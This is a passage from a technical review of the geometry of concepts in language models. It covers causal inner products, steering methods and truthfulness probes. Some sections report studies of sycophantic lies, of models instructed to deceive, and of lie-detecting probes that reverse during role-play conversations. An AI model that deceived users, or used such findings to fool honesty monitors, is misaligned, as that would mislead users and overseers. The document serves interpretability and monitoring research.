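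They find M without examining individual concepts. They assume that when a token is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, hardly helps predict whether it refers to a woman. Under this assumption, v_W·γ and v_Z·γ are uncorrelated, so v_WᵀKv_Z = 0, where K is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. Substituting v = K⁻¹u turns this condition into u_WᵀK⁻¹u_Z = 0, so M = K⁻¹ gives the orthogonality they wanted.

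The resulting formula, v = K⁻¹u, resembles the correction for correlated noise, but K describes token vectors instead of activations. Other solutions are possible because the conditions leave d positive numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

Computing K requires only the model's token vectors. When the coordinates change, K changes with them so that uᵀK⁻¹u′ keeps the same value. This solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates in the last layer, but it doesn't establish that right angles in this inner product have anything to do with meaning.

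### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a representation space of 4,096 dimensions. Park and colleagues took 22 concepts, such as verb to past tense, from a collection of analogies, and added four language pairs and the change from frequent to infrequent words. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. Tokenisation limited the choice of words, since the model splits "princess" into two tokens and the token for the French word "est" is also part of "estuary".

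The test projected each pair's difference onto the average difference of the concept's other pairs. In 26 concepts, real pairs aligned with this average much better than 100,000 random pairs did. The exception was thing to part, as in "bus" and "seats". Because each difference was left out of the average it was compared with, the 26 successes are evidence of a shared direction, and the one failure shows that passing the test isn't guaranteed.

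Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal. The main exceptions were within groups of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts. The Euclidean inner product also did surprisingly well, perhaps because the starting weights or the training procedure spread the token vectors evenly. But it gave the frequency concept large cosines with many separable concepts, and the causal inner product greatly reduced those cosines.

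The causal inner product also raised some similarities. English-to-French had small Euclidean cosines with the other language pairs, but its causal cosines were large with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish and near zero with German-to-Spanish. We would expect this if each language has its own vector. If those vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine would be −0.5 between French − English and German − French, and 0 between French − English and Spanish − German. Random token vectors wouldn't produce this pattern unless the word lists shared many French words. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean cosines didn't reflect meaning at all, while the causal ones still did.

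To test steering, Park and colleagues used 15 prompts, such as "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding K⁻¹u for gender increased the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but hardly changed the log-odds of "King" over "king". This result adds little evidence beyond the cosines, because adding a vector v at the last layer changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by v·(γ_King − γ_king) whatever the prompt. All 15 prompts therefore repeat one measurement, which is essentially the inner product between gender and capitalisation.

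### Made-up concepts are orthogonal too

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and colleagues extended the method to concepts such as "is an animal", which have no natural opposite. If adding the animal vector makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat", it must have the same inner product with every animal word. From this they proved that the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is orthogonal to the animal vector. They tested the prediction in Gemma-2B on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and found cosines close to zero between the vectors predicted to be orthogonal.

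In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) objected that almost any concepts would give this result. Multiplying the token vectors by K^(−1/2), a step called whitening, turns the causal inner product into the ordinary one. It also makes the token vectors about as orthogonal as they can be. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make them exactly orthogonal, and then every invented hierarchy obeys the theorem.

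Their example has six tokens, a to f. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". After whitening, the vector for bleggs is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for lants is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The difference, (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), is orthogonal to the blegg vector, although the categories have nothing to do with the model. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

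Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on three controls:

- emotion words, sorted into joy, sadness, anger and so on;
- five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred unrelated objects, one of which begins with toaster, penguin and jelly;
- the animal categories with random, untrained token vectors.

All three produced plots like the published ones. Words for joy lay near zero on the sadness axis, where the critics expected negative values. The nonsense categories also formed simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents) with one corner per category. Any set of independent vectors forms a simplex, so the simplices that the 2024 paper presented as a finding about categorical concepts are not evidence about the model.

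Park replied that the emotion plot contained no estimate of a vector for joy. When that vector was estimated from the same word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68. The theorem requires the second cosine to be zero for a category and its subcategory, whereas it would be 0.71 for two unrelated vectors of equal length. The emotions therefore don't show the predicted pattern. Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines, and the revised paper includes several.

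In one control, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between child − parent and parent was then far from zero. High dimension alone therefore can't explain the near-zero cosine with actual parents, because if child and parent were unrelated, child − parent would point partly away from the parent.

Another baseline supports the critics. Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors among the words, so the "mammal" list might now contain the vectors for "sandwich" and "running". Every word in the "mammal" list was still in the "animal" list, and the cosines stayed near zero. The orthogonality in the original experiment could therefore have come from the overlap between word lists, without any semantic structure.

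To reduce the overlap, they estimated each category from an independent random 70% of its words. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, but the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. This contrast is evidence of semantic structure. A stricter test could make it larger, because a word in the child's sample still has a 70% chance of being in the parent's. If the word vectors are orthogonal, each category's vector is a plain average, and the child has half as many words as the parent, the expected cosine is −0.24, close to the observed value, while samples with no words in common would give −0.58.

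The objection does not undermine two further results. When Park and colleagues estimated a category's vector from 70% of its words, the remaining words had projections onto it close to 1, as predicted, on a scale where random words were near 0. With shuffled vectors, the remaining words' projections were also near 0. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird had similar vectors in the real model but nearly orthogonal ones after shuffling.

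Steering met the theory's requirement only on average. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.22. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by 3.4, so steering substantially affected many individual pairs of animals.

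Even real semantic structure may not come from how the model uses its concepts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, built artificial word vectors from the single assumption that how often words co-occur falls exponentially with their distance in WordNet. These vectors passed the same test as Gemma's, in that child − parent was nearly orthogonal to the parent, but not when the parents were shuffled.

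The assumption also led to the new prediction that the strongest directions of variation should separate the broadest branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B, across many small trees of 15 words, with or without whitening. This is evidence that the token vectors reflect word statistics, and it is stronger because the pattern holds under both inner products. It does not show that the geometry can be used to steer a language model, since word2vec has the same geometry and is not a language model.

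### An inner product that changes from point to point

The causal inner product gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, whatever the text. In their 2026 paper, Park and colleagues start from a different principle, that two activations are close if they lead to similar output probabilities. They measure the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write L(h) for the normalising term in the softmax formula, the logarithm of the sum of exp(h·γ) over all tokens. The divergence between the outputs at h and h + d is then

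L(h + d) − L(h) − ∇L(h)·d.

This is the error of the first-order Taylor approximation to L. For a small step d, it is about ½dᵀK(h)d, where K(h) is the matrix of second derivatives of L at the activation h. This matrix is the covariance of the token vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. K(h) therefore acts as an inner product for small steps, but a different one at each activation.

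For example, suppose only "king" and "queen" have nonzero probability, p and 1 − p. The squared length of a step d is then p(1 − p)(d·u)², where u is the difference between their token vectors. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the words are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99%, so the same step is about five times as long when the words are equally likely.

At h = 0, every token has the same probability, so K(0) equals the matrix K of the earlier proposal. (An inner product K for shifts corresponds to K⁻¹ for probes.) The causal inner product is therefore the softmax geometry at the single point h = 0, which no ordinary text produces.

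No other fixed matrix would work either. Let φ(h) = ∇L(h), the average token vector under the current probabilities. If K(h) were constant, φ(h) would be a linear function of h plus a constant, so a straight path between two activations would also be straight in φ. But Park and colleagues show that paths straight in h have different effects from paths straight in φ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt gives "Paris" 89%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 10%, and another swaps the figures for the two cities. Halfway between the activations h, each word's probability is the geometric mean of its two original probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 100%. This gives each city 33% and "the" 35%. Halfway between the values of φ, the probabilities are plain averages, which gives each city 45% and "the" 10%. The straight path in h favours outputs that are plausible under both prompts. In MetaCLIP-2,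 a model that matches captions with images, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" strongly favoured pictures of a black-and-white dog.

### Steering with a probe in the dual space

This geometry suggests another way to steer with a probe. Suppose the probability of a concept is σ(β·h + b) for every activation h, where σ is the logistic function and β holds the probe's weights. We want to move from an activation h₀ to one where β·h = c, for a chosen value c, while changing the output as little as possible. Ordinary steering, h = h₀ + tβ, does this if we measure the change by the Euclidean length of the step.

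If it refers instead to the divergence from the old output to the new one, the quantity to minimise is L(h) − φ(h₀)·h, plus a constant. At the minimum, its gradient must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, which is β. The gradient of L is φ, so

φ(h) = φ(h₀) + tβ.

Park and colleagues call this dual steering. It adds the probe to the average token vector instead of to the activation. A small step Δh must then satisfy K(h)Δh = εβ, so Δh = εK(h)⁻¹β. The 2023 recipe has the same form, with a fixed K in place of K(h).

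The theorem also concerns side effects. For example, after "He is my", steering towards the feminine should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Suppose the output always splits into a choice of gender, the same for all pairs, and a choice among everything else. The divergence is then the sum of one part for each choice. The probe fixes the gender part once β·h = c, so minimising the total divergence also minimises the unwanted change.

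The equation doesn't always have a solution. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", K(h) contains no variation in gender, and no small step can produce the required change. Park and colleagues therefore solve (K(h) + αI)Δh = εβ with α = 0.005 and take many small steps, recomputing K(h) each time. With a very large α, the method would become ordinary steering.

Tests of dual steering used Gemma-3-4B, with prompts from web text and concepts such as verb to third person and English to French, and MetaCLIP-2, with objects and colours. One Gemma prompt ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while ordinary steering gave much of it to unrelated words such as "to" partway through. In MetaCLIP-2, ordinary steering from cat to dog briefly ranked a picture of both animals first.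 Overall, dual steering better preserved the total probability of the word pairs and the relative probabilities and ranking of everything else.

The advantage depends on the probe. When the probe was the mean difference between activations, ordinary steering preserved the first two quantities well for several concepts, although the ranking still shifted. One of the measures also favours dual steering, because the method minimises a very similar divergence. Tests on longer generated texts would show whether the gain matters in practice.

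The 2026 paper also corrects the evidence from 2023. Constant log-odds between "King" and "king" don't guarantee constant probabilities, because both words can become less likely as other tokens become more likely. In the earlier experiments, for example, strong steering towards the feminine after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" made "woman" the most likely word instead of "queen".

In dual steering, the readout is fully linear, with one β for all activations, but the step with the fewest side effects depends on the starting activation. Differences between the best steering directions in different contexts, like those Shafran and Geva found, therefore aren't evidence against the linear representation hypothesis's claim about readout.

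### Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by which coordinate changes leave their values the same. The table lists the most relevant measurements, each in the row for the broadest class of coordinate changes that does not affect it.

| Change of coordinates | Measurements that survive it |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a constant | Whether shifts are the same; a probe's reading, if it has a constant term; rank; the span of a set of vectors; whether subspaces intersect |
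| Rotation, reflection and one common scale factor | Cosines and right angles; leading principal components; effective number of dimensions; nearest neighbours |
| Rotation and reflection only | Lengths and distances; steering strength as a length; reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder |

The three basic linear claims (a constant shift, a linear readout and a sum of concept vectors) stay true when the representations are multiplied by any invertible matrix, but most of the evidence for them depends on the coordinates. For example, the choice of coordinates doesn't affect whether the interaction between two concepts is zero, but it does affect the size of a non-zero interaction. In the earlier example with English and French reviews, the interaction (0, 1) was 18% as long as the joint shift (4, 4). Dividing the second coordinate of both vectors by ten reduces this to 2.5%, with no change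 in what the network can do. Parallelism scores also depend on the coordinates unless they are exactly 1 or −1.

Steering strength is safer to express as a multiple of the difference between two class means, because that difference transforms with the activations when the coordinates change. An absolute length, or a limit such as "10% of the activation's length", depends on the choice of coordinates.

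Yao and colleagues also prove that, in two or more dimensions, any rule for converting probes into shifts that respects every invertible change of coordinates must turn every probe into the zero shift. Steering with a probe's weights therefore relies on an unstated inner product, usually the Euclidean one. Even fitting the probe can introduce one, since the usual penalty on large weights measures their Euclidean length.

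### Attention keys and the residual stream

Some changes of coordinates preserve the network's function when applied in one part of the network but not in another. In attention, the network multiplies each token's activation by the matrices W_Q and W_K to get a query q and a key k. The product q·k of one token's query and another's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. Replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix Λ, leaves every such product unchanged. But it changes the keys, and generally their lengths and the cosines between them. Yao and colleagues conclude that the cosine between two keys isn't a property of the function the model computes.

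Most current models also encode position by rotating pairs of entries in q and k, a method called RoPE. This restricts Λ, generally to a separate rotation and scale factor for each pair of entries. But multiplying one pair by ten in the keys and dividing it by ten in the queries is still allowed, and this changes the cosines.

The problem has practical consequences. *KeyDiff*, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosines with other keys. Two versions of a model with identical outputs could therefore discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest a distance based on how the network uses keys:

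d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ.

This is the average squared change in q·k when one key replaces the other. It has the same value in every allowed coordinate system, because Ω changes to compensate. As in the softmax geometry, the inner product comes from the computation that reads the vectors.

Most of the earlier tests use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Changing Λ inside an attention head doesn't affect these activations, so this argument doesn't rule out using cosines between them. The architecture also limits how the stream itself can be transformed without changing the model's output. In many models, each layer first divides the activation by its Euclidean length. Rotating the whole stream preserves cosines, and the weights can be adjusted to compensate, but stretching some entries would change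 the lengths and therefore the output.

This gives only weak support for using Euclidean cosines in the residual stream. After dividing by the length, the layer multiplies the entries by learned weights and matrices, so it needn't treat all directions equally. One defence of Euclidean geometry is that a trained model has one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that drawing a more general conclusion requires showing that the angles recur in separate training runs.

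### Layers before the last

The main theorems apply only to the vectors that enter the softmax. The causal inner product requires a fixed vector for each token, which middle layers don't have. Park and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that whitening works only for the final layer, and the 2026 paper leaves the geometry of earlier layers to future work. These theorems therefore don't justify applying the whitening matrix from the output vocabulary to layer 15 activations, even though the dimensions match.

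Small steps do have a counterpart in the middle layers. If J is the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last activation h, a small step d in the middle layer changes the output by a divergence of about

½dᵀJᵀK(h)Jd.

Shafran and Geva's capacity of a direction d is the square root of dᵀJᵀK(h)Jd. Few directions have much capacity, and which ones do varies with the context. If JᵀK(h)J were the inner product, most directions would therefore have almost no length, and the inner product would change from text to text. It also describes only small steps, and these are a poor guide to large ones because the basins around natural activations are flat.

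Theory thus gives no reason to prefer a particular inner product in a middle layer. A researcher can estimate a matrix from neutral text before looking at any concept, then compare the resulting cosines with those of nonsense categories and shuffled labels. Alternatively, they can use measurements that need no inner product, such as a probe's accuracy on new texts or the effect of adding the mean difference at its natural length. These measurements also suit concepts that no list of word pairs can define. Golechha and colleagues give sycophancy and truthfulness as examples.

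## Truthfulness put through every test

The tests so far have mostly succeeded on different concepts, so they don't show that any single concept passes them all. Truthfulness is a good candidate because researchers have tested it in so many ways. Statements are labeled true or false according to the facts, regardless of what the model answers.

### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

By 2023 several groups had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and critics had found that some of these probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with cleaner data in *The Geometry of Truth*. They used templates to write thousands of simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", along with negations and combinations of them.

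They first looked for where LLaMA-2 models store a statement's truth. They used a prompt with two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced some of the model's activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the activations at the statement's last word and full stop moved the model's answer towards TRUE. They took activations from these positions for the rest of the study, but left out the labelled examples, so nothing in the input suggested that a question about truth would follow.

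Probes trained only on number comparisons that used both "larger" and "smaller" classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the 13B and 70B models. The two sets of statements have almost no words in common, so smoothness does not explain the transfer.

A probe might still detect likely text instead of true text. Truth and the model's log-probability correlate at 0.95 for the Spanish statements but at −0.89 for their negations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark trained separate probes on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes worked on the Spanish statements but did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability diverge.

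In the last experiment, the researchers added a truth direction to the model's activations on false Spanish statements, subtracted it on true ones, and asked the model to judge whether each statement was true. The table gives the share of the natural probability gap between false and true statements that each intervention closed.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
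|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

At its natural length, the mean difference from sentences about cities had most of the effect that a real change in truth would have on sentences about Spanish. This is good evidence for a shared direction, but it covers the range test only at m = 1 and doesn't show whether a vector half as long would have half the effect.

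The comparison is less fair to the probe because of how Marks and Tegmark scaled the pushes. They scaled each one until the probe's own score rose from its average on false statements to its average on true ones. For a probe with weights w, the push is then the projection of the mean difference onto w, which is always shorter than the mean difference. If the cosine between the two were 0.4, the probe's push would be 40% as long as the mean difference, and its component along the mean difference would be only 16% as long. A gap like the one in the 13B model could come largely from this scaling.

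The last row is a bigger worry because a direction that has nothing to do with facts closed as much as 70% of the gap, and Marks and Tegmark say they can't explain why it worked so well. They tested every push on plain Spanish statements, where truth and probability nearly coincide. Repeating the experiment on the negated statements would separate truth from probability.

### Opposite day

A truth probe's reading should sometimes change with context, so a change is a failure of constancy only when the facts have stayed the same. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) paired a picture description saying that four children are playing in some water with a second sentence saying that the children are wet. The first sentence makes the second more likely to be true, and the truth probes responded accordingly, but they also responded to unrelated sentences,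 which they shouldn't have. When the researchers moved the first sentence's activation along the truth direction, the reading for the second moved too, which suggests that the models use this direction when they combine the two sentences.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for failures of this kind in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and balanced them so that "Yes" was right as often as "No". They gave the model each question with each answer filled in, recorded the activation at the answer, and trained a logistic probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over the questions. A shift that moves both scores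 equally cancels out, so a badly placed threshold can't produce a negative margin.

In the first experiment, a user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three exchanges, the margin on new science questions was negative, meaning that the probe scored the wrong answers higher than the right ones. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way.

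The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always using the factually correct labels. They then applied the retrained probes to two further conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed them as if it had.

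The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but it turned negative for questions on the conversation's own topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The right answer to that question is debatable, but the margin also turned negative in the chakra conversation, which was meant to leave less room for debate.

Several variations narrow down the cause:

- A conversation that Gemma itself took part in had a similar effect to the replayed one.
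- When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side being played.
- Science-fiction stories, which the user had asked for as stories, changed the margin much less.
- One extra exchange in which the model criticised its claims about chakras moved the margin part of the way back, but not above zero.

The reversal appeared in every layer where the probe reliably detects factuality, starting a little over a third of the way through the network. It was weaker in the 12B model and nearly absent in the 4B model. Qwen3 14B also showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered the subtler questions too poorly for the other conversations to be informative.

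The effect of steering also depended on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction at the token before the answer. Steering along it pushed the model towards "Yes" in an empty context and after the consciousness conversation, but towards "No" after the chakra conversation. Because this direction was fitted at a different token position from the probes, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses what the probes read.

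These results refute the claim that this probe tracks truth in every conversation, but they don't rule out a linear probe that does. The retraining made the probe robust to only one prompt. Someone could train a probe on true labels from a dozen role-plays and test it on a thirteenth. A positive margin there would be evidence that a linear probe can track truth across conversations.

### From one task to another

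Changing the task raises the same question, even without role-play. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly on seven sets of questions, from trivia to biology and school mathematics. Probes transferred among the three sets that mostly require recalling facts but did badly elsewhere. Most cosines between probes were below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal, although even much smaller cosines would be far above chance. A probe trained on all the other tasks did much worse than one trained on the target task.

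Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on all the data at once did well on everything. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even though separate probes fail to find it.

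That conclusion is premature, because one probe can work in every domain even if the domains share nothing. Suppose each domain has its own truth shift v_i, and the shifts are all at right angles. The probe w = v₁ + v₂ + … then detects them all, because w·v_i = ‖v_i‖². Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a combination. The informative test is to try a probe on a domain left out of its training set, and the probes of Azizian and colleagues failed it. Transfer between the five kinds of truth is better evidence that they share something.

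The two papers also measure different things, the correctness of the model's own answers and the truth of statements it reads. A probe can predict whether an answer is correct by detecting hard questions, without detecting whether a statement is true.

Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare probes than the ordinary cosine. They use

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test domain. This accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the Euclidean cosine. The formula has the invariance that the inner-product test demands, since any change of coordinates alters Σ and the probes in ways that cancel. It is also exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. If a domain's own probe is almost perfect, another probe whose scores closely track it must be accurate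 too. The 98% is therefore mostly arithmetic, but the 56% is a useful warning against reading much into Azizian and colleagues' cosines.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, affects how well the probes transfer. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the raw 70B model and 0.62 in its chat version.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that difficulty matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was there in a form the first probe missed. For arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on that task did poorly. Poulis and colleagues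 didn't check whether the model could do this arithmetic, so the probe may have failed because the model didn't know the answers.

### What "not" does to truth

Negation is the best-studied case of truth interacting with another concept. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. In the notation of Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, who use the same model, an activation is approximately

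h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average for the topic and polarity. The truth shift is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Their difference, 4t_P, is the interaction between truth and negation. If t_G and t_P are equally long and perpendicular, so are the two shifts, and a probe trained along the affirmative shift does no better than chance on negated statements.

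The product τ·p indicates whether the city and the country belong together. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both versions with Japan. Marks and Tegmark had already suspected that a feature like "close association" was interfering with truth. To get from association to truth, the network has to reverse the sign when the statement contains "not", and a sum of separate contributions cannot do that.

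It takes several layers for t_G to dominate t_P. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements about cities and tested it on the negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers t_G dominated, and the probe worked on negations. If these shares represent squared lengths and the vectors are at right angles, the parallelism score between the affirmative and negated shifts is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12, and becomes positive after that.

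Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the shifts for city statements and their negations were first opposite, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Model size had a similar effect, as true and false statements using "larger than" and "smaller than" separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in a common direction in the 70B model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models had more consistent truth directions, especially under negation.

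Adding the second dimension gives up the constant truth shift, at least in those layers, but keeps the linear readout, because weights at right angles to t_P can separate true from false statements under both polarities. The remaining claim can still be false, but testing it takes more than one topic. A single topic has only two truth shifts, one affirmative and one negated, and two vectors can match any two shifts. With six topics, the same two vectors have to match twelve shifts. Bürger and colleagues' detector passed a related test, identifying simple lies with about 95% accuracy, 12 points better than an earlier method.

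There has to be a limit on adding dimensions, though. If negation needs its own dimension, then role-play, sycophancy and being asked a question might too. With k such yes-or-no factors there are 2ᵏ contexts, and a subspace of 2ᵏ dimensions can hold a different truth shift for each. The hypothesis of Ying and colleagues, that directions of every degree of generality coexist, is almost as flexible, since almost any pattern of successes and failures would fit it. The two-dimensional proposal is better because it specified its extra factor and predicted results on new topics. Even so, Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that it describes an intermediate stage of the computation rather than the final encoding.

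### Truth, or what the current role stands by

The reversals in conversation could also arise because the probe never tracked truth. Let e be +1 if the role the model is playing would stand by an answer and −1 if it wouldn't. Let r be +1 if that role holds the correct view of the topic and −1 if it doesn't. An answer is true when e·r = +1. If the network encodes e along a fixed direction, a probe trained where r is always +1 will seem to track truth perfectly, but it will reverse wherever r is −1. The encoding would be perfectly linear, but "truth" would be the wrong label for it, as disc colour was in Othello.

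This fits what Lampinen and colleagues found. A role that believes in chakras is still right about sound in a vacuum, so general facts stay put. Each side of an argument stands by different answers. Writing a story doesn't commit the writer to it. Gemma's own answers, scored here as the percentage correct, also moved together with the margins:

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
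|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

A simpler version of the rival explanation is that the probe reads what the model is about to say. Two results count against this. The retrained probe learned to read the facts on opposite day while Gemma's answers were mostly wrong, and Marks and Tegmark's activations came from plain statements that no question followed. But the simpler version may explain some other results. Poulis and colleagues found that probes transferred better from arithmetic to facts when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct. If the model was about to answer in the same way in both tasks, the probes could have been reading that answer.

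Training may favour such a code. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy model in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The network first memorises the facts and only much later learns to separate true from false linearly, because this helps it predict the text that follows. But the separation helps prediction by tracking how reliable the current text is, which in ordinary writing is hard to distinguish from tracking what is true.

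Experiments with deliberate lying should separate truth from output, but only if the probes are trained the right way. When Long and colleagues told models to be deceptive, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on plain statements fell from 97% to 10%. Linear probes could predict its answers under both honest and deceptive instructions, so they infer that the factual signal survives. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction. When nearly every answer is the reverse of the truth, a probe for the answer is a probe for truth with its sign changed, so its success doesn't show which of the two the network encodes. Only a single probe that has to work under both instructions can show which one it is.

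Ying and colleagues' data contain a more direct hint. They had a model "pretend" to be dishonest and counted true statements as the lies, because true statements broke the user's expectations. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary truths. Inverting its predictions gives 0.72, so part of the model's encoding of literal truth seems to have kept its sign during the pretence. But probes trained on ordinary truths did little better than chance on the pretended lies, so the encoding was neither fully preserved nor simply reversed.

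Lampinen and colleagues' existing data could test this explanation further. After the consciousness conversation, Gemma still answered 36.4% of the topic questions correctly. If the direction tracks what the role stands by, the margins for those questions should have stayed positive while the others turned negative. If all the margins turned negative, the explanation is wrong, at least in this form. A second test would relabel the answers in many conversations by what the model says when asked sincerely, train one probe on these labels, and try it on new conversations. The new label is justified only if it predicts those conversations better than truth does, because otherwise relabelling only protects the hypothesis from being refuted.

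A curved encoding and a mislabelled concept can produce the same margin. The margin measures only the part of the shift that lies along the old probe, so it falls to zero both when the shift rotates by 90 degrees and when half of the questions have switched sides. To tell these apart, a researcher could compare the full difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" on each question at each turn of the conversation. In a curved encoding, the shift that goes with truth would rotate, so halfway through the conversation it would be about as long as before but point in a new direction. With a mislabelled concept, each question's shift would stay on the same line and change sign when the role changes its answer.

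Even when the model is in its usual role, "what the role stands by" might not be truth. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used uncontroversial statements, and they note that this prevents them from distinguishing truth from what people commonly believe. It would help to test the direction on questions that the model gets wrong with an empty context. If the direction favours the wrong answers, it tracks something closer to belief.

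### Test by test

Detecting truthfulness in a model and steering it usually require different directions, as the comparison on TruthfulQA showed. In an extreme case, Ying and colleagues' general direction classified statements well, but steering Llama-3.1-8B with it lowered the log-odds of right answers over wrong ones by 0.07 on average, while directions specific to one domain raised them by 0.05. Both effects are tiny, changing the odds by 5% to 7%, and both come from classifier directions, which often steer badly even when the encoding is linear.

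The last column lists experiments that none of these studies ran.

| Test | Result for truthfulness | Not run |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One push of natural length closed most of the gap between false and true (Marks and Tegmark) | Log-odds curves over many strengths, one activation at a time |
| Constancy across topics and tasks | Passes across simple facts; mostly fails for harder tasks and sycophantic lies (Poulis and colleagues; Ying and colleagues) | Steering with one fixed vector across all of these tasks |
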